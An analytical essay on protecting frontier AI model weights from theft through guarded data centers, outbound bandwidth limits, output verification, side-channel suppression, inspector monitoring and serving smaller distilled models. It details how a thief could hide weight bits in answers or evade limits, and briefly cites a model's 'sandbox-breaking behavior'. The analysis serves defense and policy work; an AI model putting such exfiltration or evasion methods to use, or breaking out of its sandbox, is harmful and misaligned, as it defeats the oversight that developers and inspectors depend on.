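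A developer could keep the enclaves but give up complete isolation, using a few controlled connections to carry requests in and answers out. RAND's 2024 report allows this at SL4 but not at SL5 with today's hardware. For a public service, "highly secure" therefore realistically means something close to SL4.

### RAND's data center for inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center that only runs finished models. RAND wants it to withstand attacks by the most capable states and relies on three techniques to do so.

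The first technique is strict partitioning, which divides the system into separate parts so that a break-in at one doesn't open the others. RAND also includes data diodes, devices that carry data in one direction only, typically because an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A site has to receive questions and send answers, so it could use one diode for each direction. An attacker who sent malicious data in would get nothing back over the same line, which makes it much harder to explore the system remotely. The last technique is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design follows its rules. RAND applies it to the protocols that pass messages between the parts.

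Proofs of this kind are practical only for small systems, which is one reason RAND leaves out every feature the site doesn't strictly need. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. It now thinks companies can build these sites with proven technologies, but the sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It also urges interested organisations to start detailed design and prototyping, which suggests the design still exists mainly on paper.

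Slides by Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, show how engineers arrive at such limits. Comer works at RAND, and the two men set out to protect an AI data center from a state. They listed the steps the data center has to perform, removed as many as they could, and then worked out what each remaining part must never be able to do. Their decisions, with the likely effect on a commercial service, were these:

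| Question | Decision | Effect on a public service |
|---|---|---|
| Must the site always be available? | No, it can work intermittently and with delays | Rules out live chat and voice |
| What software and connections does it have? | Fixed software and no networking | Rules out online access and frequent updates |
| Can it use a standard design? | No, it needs a custom one for a single purpose | Rules out renting an ordinary cloud region |
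| What can people bring in? | Only restricted physical inputs | Slows repairs and new chips |
| Who works there? | As few people as possible | Reduces the danger from insiders but slows repairs |

An analyst who sends a batch of classified documents and collects the results the next morning could tolerate all of this, but a company that sells a coding assistant could not.

### What an outbound limit buys

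The limit on outbound data is the part of these designs that a public service could most easily adopt. Even a thief who controls every program at a site can't send data out faster than the hardware allows. A company would need to find how low it can set the limit while still delivering answers to its customers.

A token takes about two bytes, since two bytes can distinguish 65,536 possibilities and a model's vocabulary is usually somewhat larger than that. At 50 tokens a second, each user needs 100 bytes a second. If a thief could use the whole limit, the time to leak the weights would be

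size of the weights ÷ (users × tokens per second × bytes per token).

| Simultaneous users | Lowest workable limit | Time to leak 1 terabyte | Time to leak Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 MB per second | 116 days | 181 days |
| 10,000 | 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 18 days |
| 100,000 | 10 MB per second | 1.2 days | 1.8 days |
| 1,000,000 | 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 4.3 hours |

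With 1,000 users, a security team has almost four months to notice that something is wrong. With 100,000, it has about a day.

Large sites would easily reach the lower rows. The 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE could load about 11,000 copies of a model like K3. If each copy answered only ten people at a time, the site would serve 110,000 people at once.

The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave an enclave. That is a safe assumption for a few thousand researchers, but a site with 100,000 users sends 864 gigabytes a day, nearly as much as a one-terabyte model. Concentrating a company's public traffic at a few sites therefore weakens the protection that makes those sites attractive. If the assumption fails, the draft requires other controls but doesn't specify them, and it leaves the size of the limit open.

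The times in the table could be too long or too short. They are too long if the thief compresses the weights first, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns. A thief who could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, would need 29 days instead of 116. The paper still lists strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, and credits the idea to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt.

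These times are too short because a thief who used the whole limit would leave no room for customers' answers, and the company would notice within minutes. To stay hidden, a thief would have to use only the capacity that customers leave idle. The limit has to allow for the busiest hour, so more capacity is idle at night. A big central site would leave a smaller share idle because its combined traffic is steadier. Based on the chat logs that Xia and colleagues studied, a limit set for the peak would be about a quarter idle at the quietest hour at a site serving all five regions, and about two-thirds idle at a site serving only the region with the steadiest traffic.

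A company could also divide a large site into many enclaves, each with its own limit. If 100 enclaves served 1,000 users each, a thief inside one of them would again need 116 days. But if the thief found a flaw in their shared software, each enclave could leak a different hundredth of the file, and the theft would take 1.2 days. The same is true of 100 separate sites. Dividing the traffic protects well against a dishonest technician with access to one room, but hardly at all against a shared flaw. The draft doesn't specify whether a separate enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

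### Sending less out

If the limit on outgoing data is too loose, the draft suggests sending less data. One way is to keep the model's reasoning inside the enclave. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer, sending only the answer cuts the traffic by two-thirds, and the limit can fall by the same share. At the site with 100,000 users, the time to leak a terabyte would rise from 1.2 days to 3.5. The saving grows with the length of the reasoning, but companies that already hide the reasoning from customers would gain little.

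Another suggestion is to let the model inside the enclave write only a high-level plan, which a less capable model outside carries out. A coding assistant might send out ten lines of instructions instead of a thousand lines of code. This works well when the plan is the hard part of the job.

Each site would also have to bundle the tokens of many users into each message and have a gateway outside unpack them. A service that streams an answer usually sends each token or two in a separate message, and each message needs at least 40 bytes of addressing information. If the limit had to allow for this, it would be about 20 times higher than the table assumes. Even well-compressed speech takes around 3 kilobytes a second, 30 times as much as text, so the sensible solution is to send text out and have a small speech model outside read it aloud.

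Compression can reduce the traffic much further. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on text written by AI models. In the basic method, the sender and receiver run the same small language model, which predicts the next token. The better the prediction, the fewer bits the sender needs to correct it. This method can reduce text to about a tenth of its size, compared with about a third for an ordinary compression program. Asking the model that wrote the text to shorten it before compression reduced it to about 3 percent of its original size.

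English text has roughly four characters, or four bytes, per token. A tenth of that is 0.4 bytes, compared with two in the table, so the site with 100,000 users could protect a terabyte for about 6 days. At 3 percent, it could protect it for about 19 days, but customers would get the shorter answers. The company would also need chips outside the enclave to run the small model for every user.

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the site writes an answer, generates yes-or-no questions about it, and revises it based on the large model's replies. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the site can run its own copy of the small model to generate the same ones. Ten replies take ten bits, compared with thousands for a full answer. If every 500-token answer took ten bits, the site with 100,000 users could set its limit on outgoing data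 so low that a terabyte would take two and a half years to leak.

The method's results are less impressive than the paper's title. Anthropic's small model Haiku, with ten bits of help from the much larger Opus, solved between 23 and 72 percent of the easier benchmark problems that it had got wrong and a larger model had got right. On harder benchmarks the share was 7 to 38 percent. But Rinberg and colleagues also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, and it did nearly as well:

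| Benchmark | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers them |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, geometry | 28% | 37% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 11% | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The drop on AIME is about one problem in 34, so it could be chance. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from giving Haiku a second pass, and little from Opus. Customers who pay for a frontier model wouldn't accept this as a substitute, but a company could use it for easy requests and save its bandwidth for the harder ones.

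### Checking the answers for hidden weights

An attacker who controls the serving software could hide a few bits of the weights in the wording of each ordinary-looking answer, and an accomplice with a customer account could collect them. The limit on outbound data also restricts this kind of theft, but it is loose at a busy site.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to detect the theft of a model's weights. A model picks each token partly at random, but the software generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. A second server, on separate and better-protected machines, can repeat the calculation with the same seed and check whether it gets the same token. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so even untampered answers don't always match exactly. The method therefore estimates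 how likely each token would be in an untampered run and flags very unlikely ones as suspicious.

On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, this method left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for hidden data, with few false alarms. For a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, the researchers estimate that leaking the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That is close to the table's case of 100,000 users, so the method could restore most of the protection that a busy site loses.

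The check uses chip time, but much less than writing the answers did, because the second server can read a finished answer all at once. The researchers put this at three to ten times the speed of writing it token by token. The check also catches ordinary bugs. But it covers only data that leaves as model output, the second server needs its own copy of the weights, and nobody has shown that it works as well on a model with trillions of parameters. A hardware limit is cruder but doesn't depend on the check.

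Data can also leak through radio signals, power use or sound. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a guarded site doesn't need to stop these leaks completely. (The institute works on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI.) The post estimates that if a few kilobits a second are tolerable, enclosures, sensors and jamming equipment would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the chips. Tolerating that much is reasonable for large files, because a terabyte would take 28 years to leak at 9 kilobits a second. But the estimate comes from a three-week study and covers equipment, not guards. An encryption key would also still leak in a fraction of a second, so keys need much stricter protection.

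### Keeping weights in few places so that others can watch

Theft aside, some researchers want few sites because they think governments may one day agree to limit dangerous uses of AI. No government could check that an agreement was being kept if copies of the model were running in unknown places.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, set out two conditions for checking how anyone uses a model. The inspectors have to know about every running copy, and every known copy has to run with the agreed safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. They considered several ways to meet the first condition:

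| Approach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights in one or a few monitored data centers | Security has to withstand the developer and the host country too |
| Encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them | The chips may not be secure enough |
| Run a small part of the model, such as one layer, at a central site | Someone might be able to reproduce the missing part |
| Restrict what nearly all AI chips in the world can run | Governments would have to cover almost every chip |

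Scher and Thiergart judged the first approach the most promising and thought it might be feasible within one to five years. Thiergart is also the first author named on the draft SL5 standard, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent support for keeping weights at few sites. Running one layer centrally would be very slow over long distances, as Cunningham's experiment with a split model showed.

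Confining weights so that inspectors can monitor them is harder than confining them to prevent theft. To prevent theft, a site has to keep outsiders away from the weights, and the developer shares that goal. An inspector also has to worry that the developer will make a secret copy. Even excellent guards may not prevent this, because they work for the developer.

Low limits on outbound bandwidth could also help. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and links to the outside that would be fast enough to send answers but too slow for joining a large training run. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* compares this with network taps, which record traffic. An inspector could log the tokens that enter and leave a server and rerun the work on another cluster to check the result.

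Taps raise a privacy problem because the traffic contains customers' text and business secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which the inspector at first receives only signed fingerprints of the records, while the company keeps the records. The inspector can then pick some records at random, and the company has to submit them to a sealed environment that reports only whether they check out. Cheating is risky because the company can't predict which records the inspector will pick, and the fingerprints would expose any later change.

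Monitoring is much easier with three sites than with thirty, because each one needs taps, inspectors and cameras. A government would probably resist having foreign inspectors in buildings that also do other work, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers apart from military bases and other computing.

### What a developer would give up

**Time.** A company can't easily turn an ordinary data center into one of these sites. The draft starts with the requirements that take longest, such as constructing buildings and getting new security features into chips, because nobody can add them at short notice. Anthropic has long contracts for other companies' data centers, so it would have to persuade the owners to rebuild, or keep paying for those buildings and use them for less sensitive work.

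**Power.** Serving all of a large developer's customers would take two to four sites the size of the largest AI data center in the world, and such sites are scarce. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends more data centers, the opposite of concentration, to add computing power and provide backups. It says this will take faster permits and more electricity generation. Two or three sites far apart would be enough for backup, but a company that needs chips now can find them faster in many medium-sized buildings than in a few enormous ones.

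Availability would also suffer in smaller ways. The encryption devices between buildings are supposed to cut the connection if they fail, which is safe but stops work. The draft leaves open, for now, how to provide spares without weakening that protection.

**Slower updates.** Engineers at a large service change the software constantly to make it faster, fix faults and support new models. In an enclave, every change has to be tested and signed, and nobody can log in to try a quick repair. Under RAND's design, the software does not change at all. A rival with ordinary data centers could cut the cost of each answer several times while the secure site waited for approval of one improvement. Slow updates also delay security fixes, although a system with so little outside connection offers fewer ways to exploit a flaw.

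**Staff.** Just keeping two fully vetted people on site around the clock takes at least nine employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. Every electrician, cooling engineer and chip supplier without the top vetting level needs a constant escort from someone who has it, and a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs repairs every day.

Vetted people are also hard to find. In *Security*, Thiergart called the US government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry, which depends heavily on staff who aren't US citizens. She also thought that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers would refuse to move to data centers in the desert. It is uncertain whether a private company can vet people well enough. The draft leaves open whether the government would have to help,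 and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the necessary monitoring.

Serving from a few sites would limit sales. Customers who must process data in their own country couldn't use the model unless one of the sites was there, and governments that want a national data center running the best model would be disappointed.

A developer that serves its model from a few sites could still sell it through cloud partners. Under Anthropic's arrangement with Microsoft for Fable 5, Microsoft handles the login and billing while the model runs elsewhere. But a cloud company that only passes on requests earns nothing from renting out machines, so it has less reason to promote the model, and customers who need certain US government approvals have to use Bedrock.

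### How the designers answer

The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need to, but doesn't ask them to work this way today. Only models that pass a danger threshold set by the company would go into enclaves. This answers much of the objection about cost, because the company would bear the daily inconvenience only for its most dangerous models, and only once it judged the threat serious enough. It would still have to pay for the buildings years earlier.

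To protect productivity, the draft lets engineers work from secure offices in places where they want to live, and lets models run experiments outside the enclaves under looser rules. It acknowledges that some requirements are far from current practice and asks companies for ideas that would keep both the security and the speed. Thiergart has suggested that governments could offset some of the expense, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a certain security level.

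Comer and Young go further, arguing that security doesn't have to reduce usability as much as people think. They found it possible to balance security and usability when the designers knew exactly what the users needed, and they see limited promise in the usual method of adding controls to a general-purpose data center. Their criticism of existing data centers is reasonable, but their own solution satisfies users by choosing ones who can tolerate delays. The same approach seems unlikely to satisfy the customers of a live chat service.

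These replies are convincing for a model that a company uses mostly for its own research, but weaker for one meant mainly to earn money from millions of people, where the draft's only reply is a prediction that such income will matter less in future. A developer could adopt the cheapest parts of the designs for a public service, such as hardware limits, signed software and checks on outgoing answers, without waiting for a new building.

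RAND's claim that companies could start building now is compatible with the task force's target of 2028 or 2029, because RAND has in mind a much more limited site, while the task force wants one that also supports research. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028, so the buildings might be ready no earlier than the models they are supposed to protect. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the effort was probably about three years late.

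## Could companies serve only smaller models widely?

A company that keeps its best model in a few guarded buildings may have customers elsewhere who want local processing or a national data center. It could sell them a smaller model, perhaps distilled from the largest one, from ordinary data centers around the world, and reserve the largest for its own staff and selected customers. The draft SL5 standard would allow this, because it would require enclaves only for models above a danger threshold.

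### How distillation works

The developer gives the large model (the "teacher") many prompts and records its answers. It then trains a smaller model (the "student") on these examples until the student produces similar text.

A developer that owns the teacher can also record the probability that it gives to every possible next token, and train the student to match these probabilities. A common measure of the mismatch adds up

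*p* × log₂(*p*/*q*)

over the possible tokens, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. Suppose that only three tokens are plausible. The teacher gives them 90, 9 and 1 percent, and the student gives them 60, 30 and 10. The mismatch is 0.34 bits, and it would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink this number over a huge amount of text.

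The student has its own weights, so someone who steals it doesn't get the teacher's. They do get some of the teacher's abilities, including dangerous ones if the training text covers them.

Developers don't always disclose whether they made a smaller model this way. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports training its largest model partly on text that other models generated, but the description of the training data doesn't name those models. Companies also keep their models' sizes secret, so price is only a rough guide to which of two models is smaller.

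### Restricting access does not restrict the weights

Anthropic did something like this in 2026. From early April, it gave only a few customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Everyone else had to use less capable Claude models.

But this only limited who the customers were, and the weights still went to another company's machines. *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, from LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many AI services, gives instructions for calling Mythos Preview through Bedrock. Since AWS runs Bedrock on its own infrastructure, at least one Amazon site almost certainly held a copy of the weights. The sample code uses Northern Virginia, but that is also LiteLLM's default region, so it is weak evidence of where the copy was. Still, with few customers, Anthropic needed few replicas.

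On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the two share the same underlying model. According to Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards*, Anthropic calls the safeguards a configuration overlay, separate from the weights, that it applies when the model runs. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share "identical model weights," and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions as one underlying model.

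Every site that serves Fable 5.1 therefore also holds Mythos 5.1. Bedrock offers Fable 5.1 through both a US and a global profile, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, so the model that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers may be in several regions. A thief who copied the weights from any of these sites could run Mythos 5.1 without Fable's extra safeguards. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

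Access limits still help against customers who would misuse the model, and there are far more of them than people able to steal it. But the limits don't reduce the number of sites from which the model could be stolen.

### Does the same hold for GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI also limits what most customers can do with GPT-6 Astra. The widely released version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). OpenAI gives vetted defenders fuller access through a programme called Daybreak.

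Both groups appear to use the same weights. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI attributes its test results to Astra "with Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration." This wording suggests one model with different settings, although OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the weights are identical.

OpenAI trained Astra itself to refuse some requests, in addition to putting filters around it. In a test using prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A thief would therefore have to train Astra further to remove the refusals. People have done this to many open-weight models at modest cost, so it would be a minor obstacle for a state. Someone who stole Mythos 5.1 would face a similar obstacle for some requests, since Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious coding tasks about as often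 as other recent Claude models.

OpenAI's newer cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, is different because it has its own weights. It is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI introduced it in November 2026 and offered it first to selected customers (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026)). OpenAI could keep this model at one site while serving Astra everywhere.

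A thief who took only Astra would lack GPT-6 Cyber's extra training but little else. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known flaws in remote systems. Willison reports 42.4 percent for Astra, though the test settings may have differed. OpenAI puts both models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. Keeping GPT-6 Cyber's weights at few sites would therefore protect an improvement to a dangerous ability that Astra already has.

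Developers can also leave abilities out of a model. Anthropic deliberately did not train Claude Opus 5 in offensive cyber skills, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. While training Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the low-level code that runs on AI chips (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). The company says this did not affect the model's coding ability.

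| Where the developer puts the limit | Example | What a thief with the weights would face |
|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting and filters around the model | Fable 5.1's extra safeguards | No obstacle |
| Refusals trained into the model | GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 | Some further training to remove them |
| Extra skills only in a separate model | GPT-6 Cyber | Has to steal that model too |
| Skills left out in training | Opus 5 and offensive hacking | Has to train the skill in |

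Of these limits, only leaving out skills would, without making a widely served model smaller, make it less dangerous if its weights were stolen. But this is hard to sustain, because general improvements in coding also tend to make a model better at finding flaws in software.

### Two models behind one service

Fable already combines a larger model with less capable ones, which can answer when Fable's safeguards block a request. Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.2, blocked cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8, while biology questions go to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less dangerous than Fable 5 in that field, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

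Bedrock made the same switch for Fable 5, AWS said in July, and customers don't have to choose a model for each question. Developers who call Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API have to configure the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

This arrangement doesn't help keep the weights at few sites, because most requests still go to the larger model. Fable has to run wherever there are enough chips to handle those requests, and the service also needs a copy of each Opus model. A company that wanted to confine its largest model would instead have to answer with a smaller model by default and send only the hardest questions to the large one.

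Anthropic already advises customers to start tasks with Opus 5.5 and bring in Fable 5.2 as an "advisor" on the difficult parts, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. If Opus ran everywhere and Fable at a few sites, Opus could consult Fable from another continent without much added delay, since hard questions take a long time to answer anyway.

This could greatly reduce the computing power that the secure sites need. Suppose that the large model writes 10 percent of all tokens, and that each of its tokens takes twice as much computing as one from the small model. (Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, but price is only a rough guide to computing cost.) The large model's share of the computing would be

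(0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 18 percent.

If Anthropic uses 1 to 2 gigawatts for serving at the end of 2026, as estimated earlier, the large model would need about 0.2 to 0.4 gigawatts, less than half the power of Colossus 2. If the large model wrote 30 percent of the tokens, it would need 46 percent of the serving power, which one site the size of Colossus 2 could just about handle.

The actual share sent to the larger model is hard to predict. SpecRelay made a similar choice between a laptop model and a larger cloud model, and the share sent to the cloud varied widely from test to test. The service also has to recognise a hard question before trying to answer it, and customers will notice when it guesses wrong.

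Another option is to sell the model's finished work instead of access to the model. Anthropic offers all its Claude Enterprise customers Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2 to scan their code for flaws and suggest fixes, but only vetted customers can use Mythos directly. Where the model runs doesn't matter to a company that scans its code overnight, so a developer could offer a product like this from one secure site.

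### What customers would give up

The gap between a company's largest model and the next one down can be surprisingly small. Anthropic published scores for three of its models. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 three weeks later and Fable 5.2 on 9 November:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
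| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| Remote work (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |

The two cybersecurity rows give scores for the Mythos versions instead of Fable, and for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards, so they are the best guide to what a thief would get.

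Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on every test here and on all but one of the measures in Anthropic's full table, so for seven weeks a customer who could only buy Opus would have lost almost nothing. Fable's scores might be slightly too low because its safeguards were on and could have blocked some questions. That probably made little difference, at least in the science test, where Mythos 5.2 scored only 0.7 points higher than Fable 5.2.

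Fable 5.2 then moved ahead again, especially on long, open-ended work. It nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index, but Opus 5.5 was still slightly better on one measure of office work. These results fit Anthropic's advice to use Opus for most everyday tasks.

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than Fable 5.1. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price. A developer that withheld its larger model could not charge the higher price for it and might lose the customers with the hardest problems, but most everyday users could get by with the smaller model.

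OpenAI's customers would have lost more. According to OpenAI figures cited by The Next Web (2026), Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, against 83.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 57.9 percent against 37.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 64.6 percent against 22.4 on a set of scientific tasks. Some of this gap is due to age rather than size, since Sol belongs to the previous generation. A developer that wanted to hold back its largest model would therefore need to update its smaller one often.

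A company that served only smaller models widely would also have to keep up with rivals that sell their best models to everyone. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could have done this with Opus 5.5 alone, at least for coding. By Anthropic's own figures, Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of Astra on FrontierCode and slightly behind it on FrontierSWE. A company whose smaller model is well behind its rivals' flagships would lose far more business.

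### How much safer would it be?

The earlier model of theft risk can give a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a company has 30 sites, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing its weights, and a 5 percent yearly shared risk that exposes everything the company has. If every site holds the large model, the yearly chance of losing it is 29.7 percent. If only three sites hold it and all 30 hold the smaller one, that chance falls to 7.8 percent. The chance that something gets stolen is still 29.7 percent, which includes a 21.9 percent chance that the thief gets only the smaller model.

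The benefit depends on how much less harm the theft of the smaller model would do. If it would do half as much harm as the theft of the large model, the benefit is equivalent to cutting the risk of losing the large model from 29.7 to 18.8 percent. If it would do 80 percent as much, the equivalent cut is to 25.3 percent. At well-protected sites with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent each, the change would matter much less, because the risk of losing the large model falls only from 7.8 to 5.3 percent.

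One way to estimate the harm from a stolen model is to measure its lead over the models that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models, many of them open-weight, are six and a half months behind the best American ones.

Suppose the smaller model is three to six weeks behind the larger one. Anthropic took about that long after releasing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to release a comparable or better Opus model, except that Opus 5 had weaker cyber skills. Stealing the larger model would give a thief a four-month lead over free models, and stealing the smaller one would give about two and a half to three and a half months. By this crude measure, losing the smaller model would do roughly 60 to 80 percent as much harm as losing the larger.

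This is a fairly weak result for the proposal, which would look better if the developer served a model three or four months behind its best. Something as good would soon be free to download, so a thief would gain little, but the model would also be harder to sell.

The lead in a particular skill can also differ greatly from the average lead. A stolen model that is ordinary at most things might still be the best available at designing a virus, and a free model with that skill could be much more than four months away. For this kind of danger, a developer should judge the smaller model by its ability at the specific task, not by its general ranking.

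### Why a smaller model can still be dangerous

A smaller model can still be dangerous. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards beat Mythos 5.1 on both cybersecurity tests in the table. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, and only to vetted customers. If Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 in a guarded building and put Opus 5.5 everywhere, Opus 5.5 would have been the more useful model to steal for hacking.

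Anthropic seems to share this concern, since security teams have to apply for the full cyber abilities of Opus 5.5 and even of Sonnet 5.5, a lower-tier model. Google similarly offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version of one of its smaller models, only to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. These restrictions again limit access without changing what the weights of Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 can do.

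A smaller model is also easier to steal and run. Suppose a student model is a tenth the size of Kimi K3, or about 156 gigabytes. A thief could run it on one chip instead of the eight that K3 needs. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 21 minutes instead of three and a half hours.

Limits on outgoing data would also protect the student less well. At a site with 100,000 simultaneous users and the lowest workable limit, a thief using the whole limit would need about 1.8 days to send out K3 but 4.3 hours to send out the student. A company that replaced its large model with a small one at its ordinary sites could easily end up with weights that are less valuable but more likely to be stolen. The theft-risk calculation assumed that both models were equally easy to steal, so it probably overstates the proposal's benefit.

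The smaller model has one security advantage. It needs fewer chips per user, so a company can serve the same traffic from fewer or smaller sites. The company could then avoid its least secure buildings, but it could equally put the model in more places, which is the purpose of the proposal.

### Rivals who train on the answers

A rival can also distil a model without the developer's permission by training on the answers it gets through ordinary customer accounts. The rival normally sees only text, so this method is cruder than the developer's own distillation.

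In June 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distil Claude, according to the Atlantic Council. 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure of more than 151 million messages in three months. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, that would be 151 billion tokens. Even at Fable 5.2's price, those answers would cost only about $6 million, plus a charge for the questions, compared with RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4.

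The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, according to 80,000 Hours. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be 13 months behind, about twice the actual lag. The true share could be quite different, because distillation is hidden and Chinese companies are also inventive.

Moving the large model to three secure sites would not stop a rival from learning from it if ordinary customers could still use it. Selling those customers only a smaller model would help, because a rival could then learn only from that one.

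Restricted companies could still reach the most capable models through the selected customers. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export rules on AI didn't stop this, because they didn't extend a parent company's restrictions to its subsidiaries. But a developer with a few hundred customers can check who owns each one much more carefully than a developer with millions.

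Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic prevents customers from editing Claude's earlier messages, which distillers had done to try to extract its reasoning. It has reported that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. If the figure is right, 151 million messages would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 million. A determined rival could make up some of the difference by opening more accounts.
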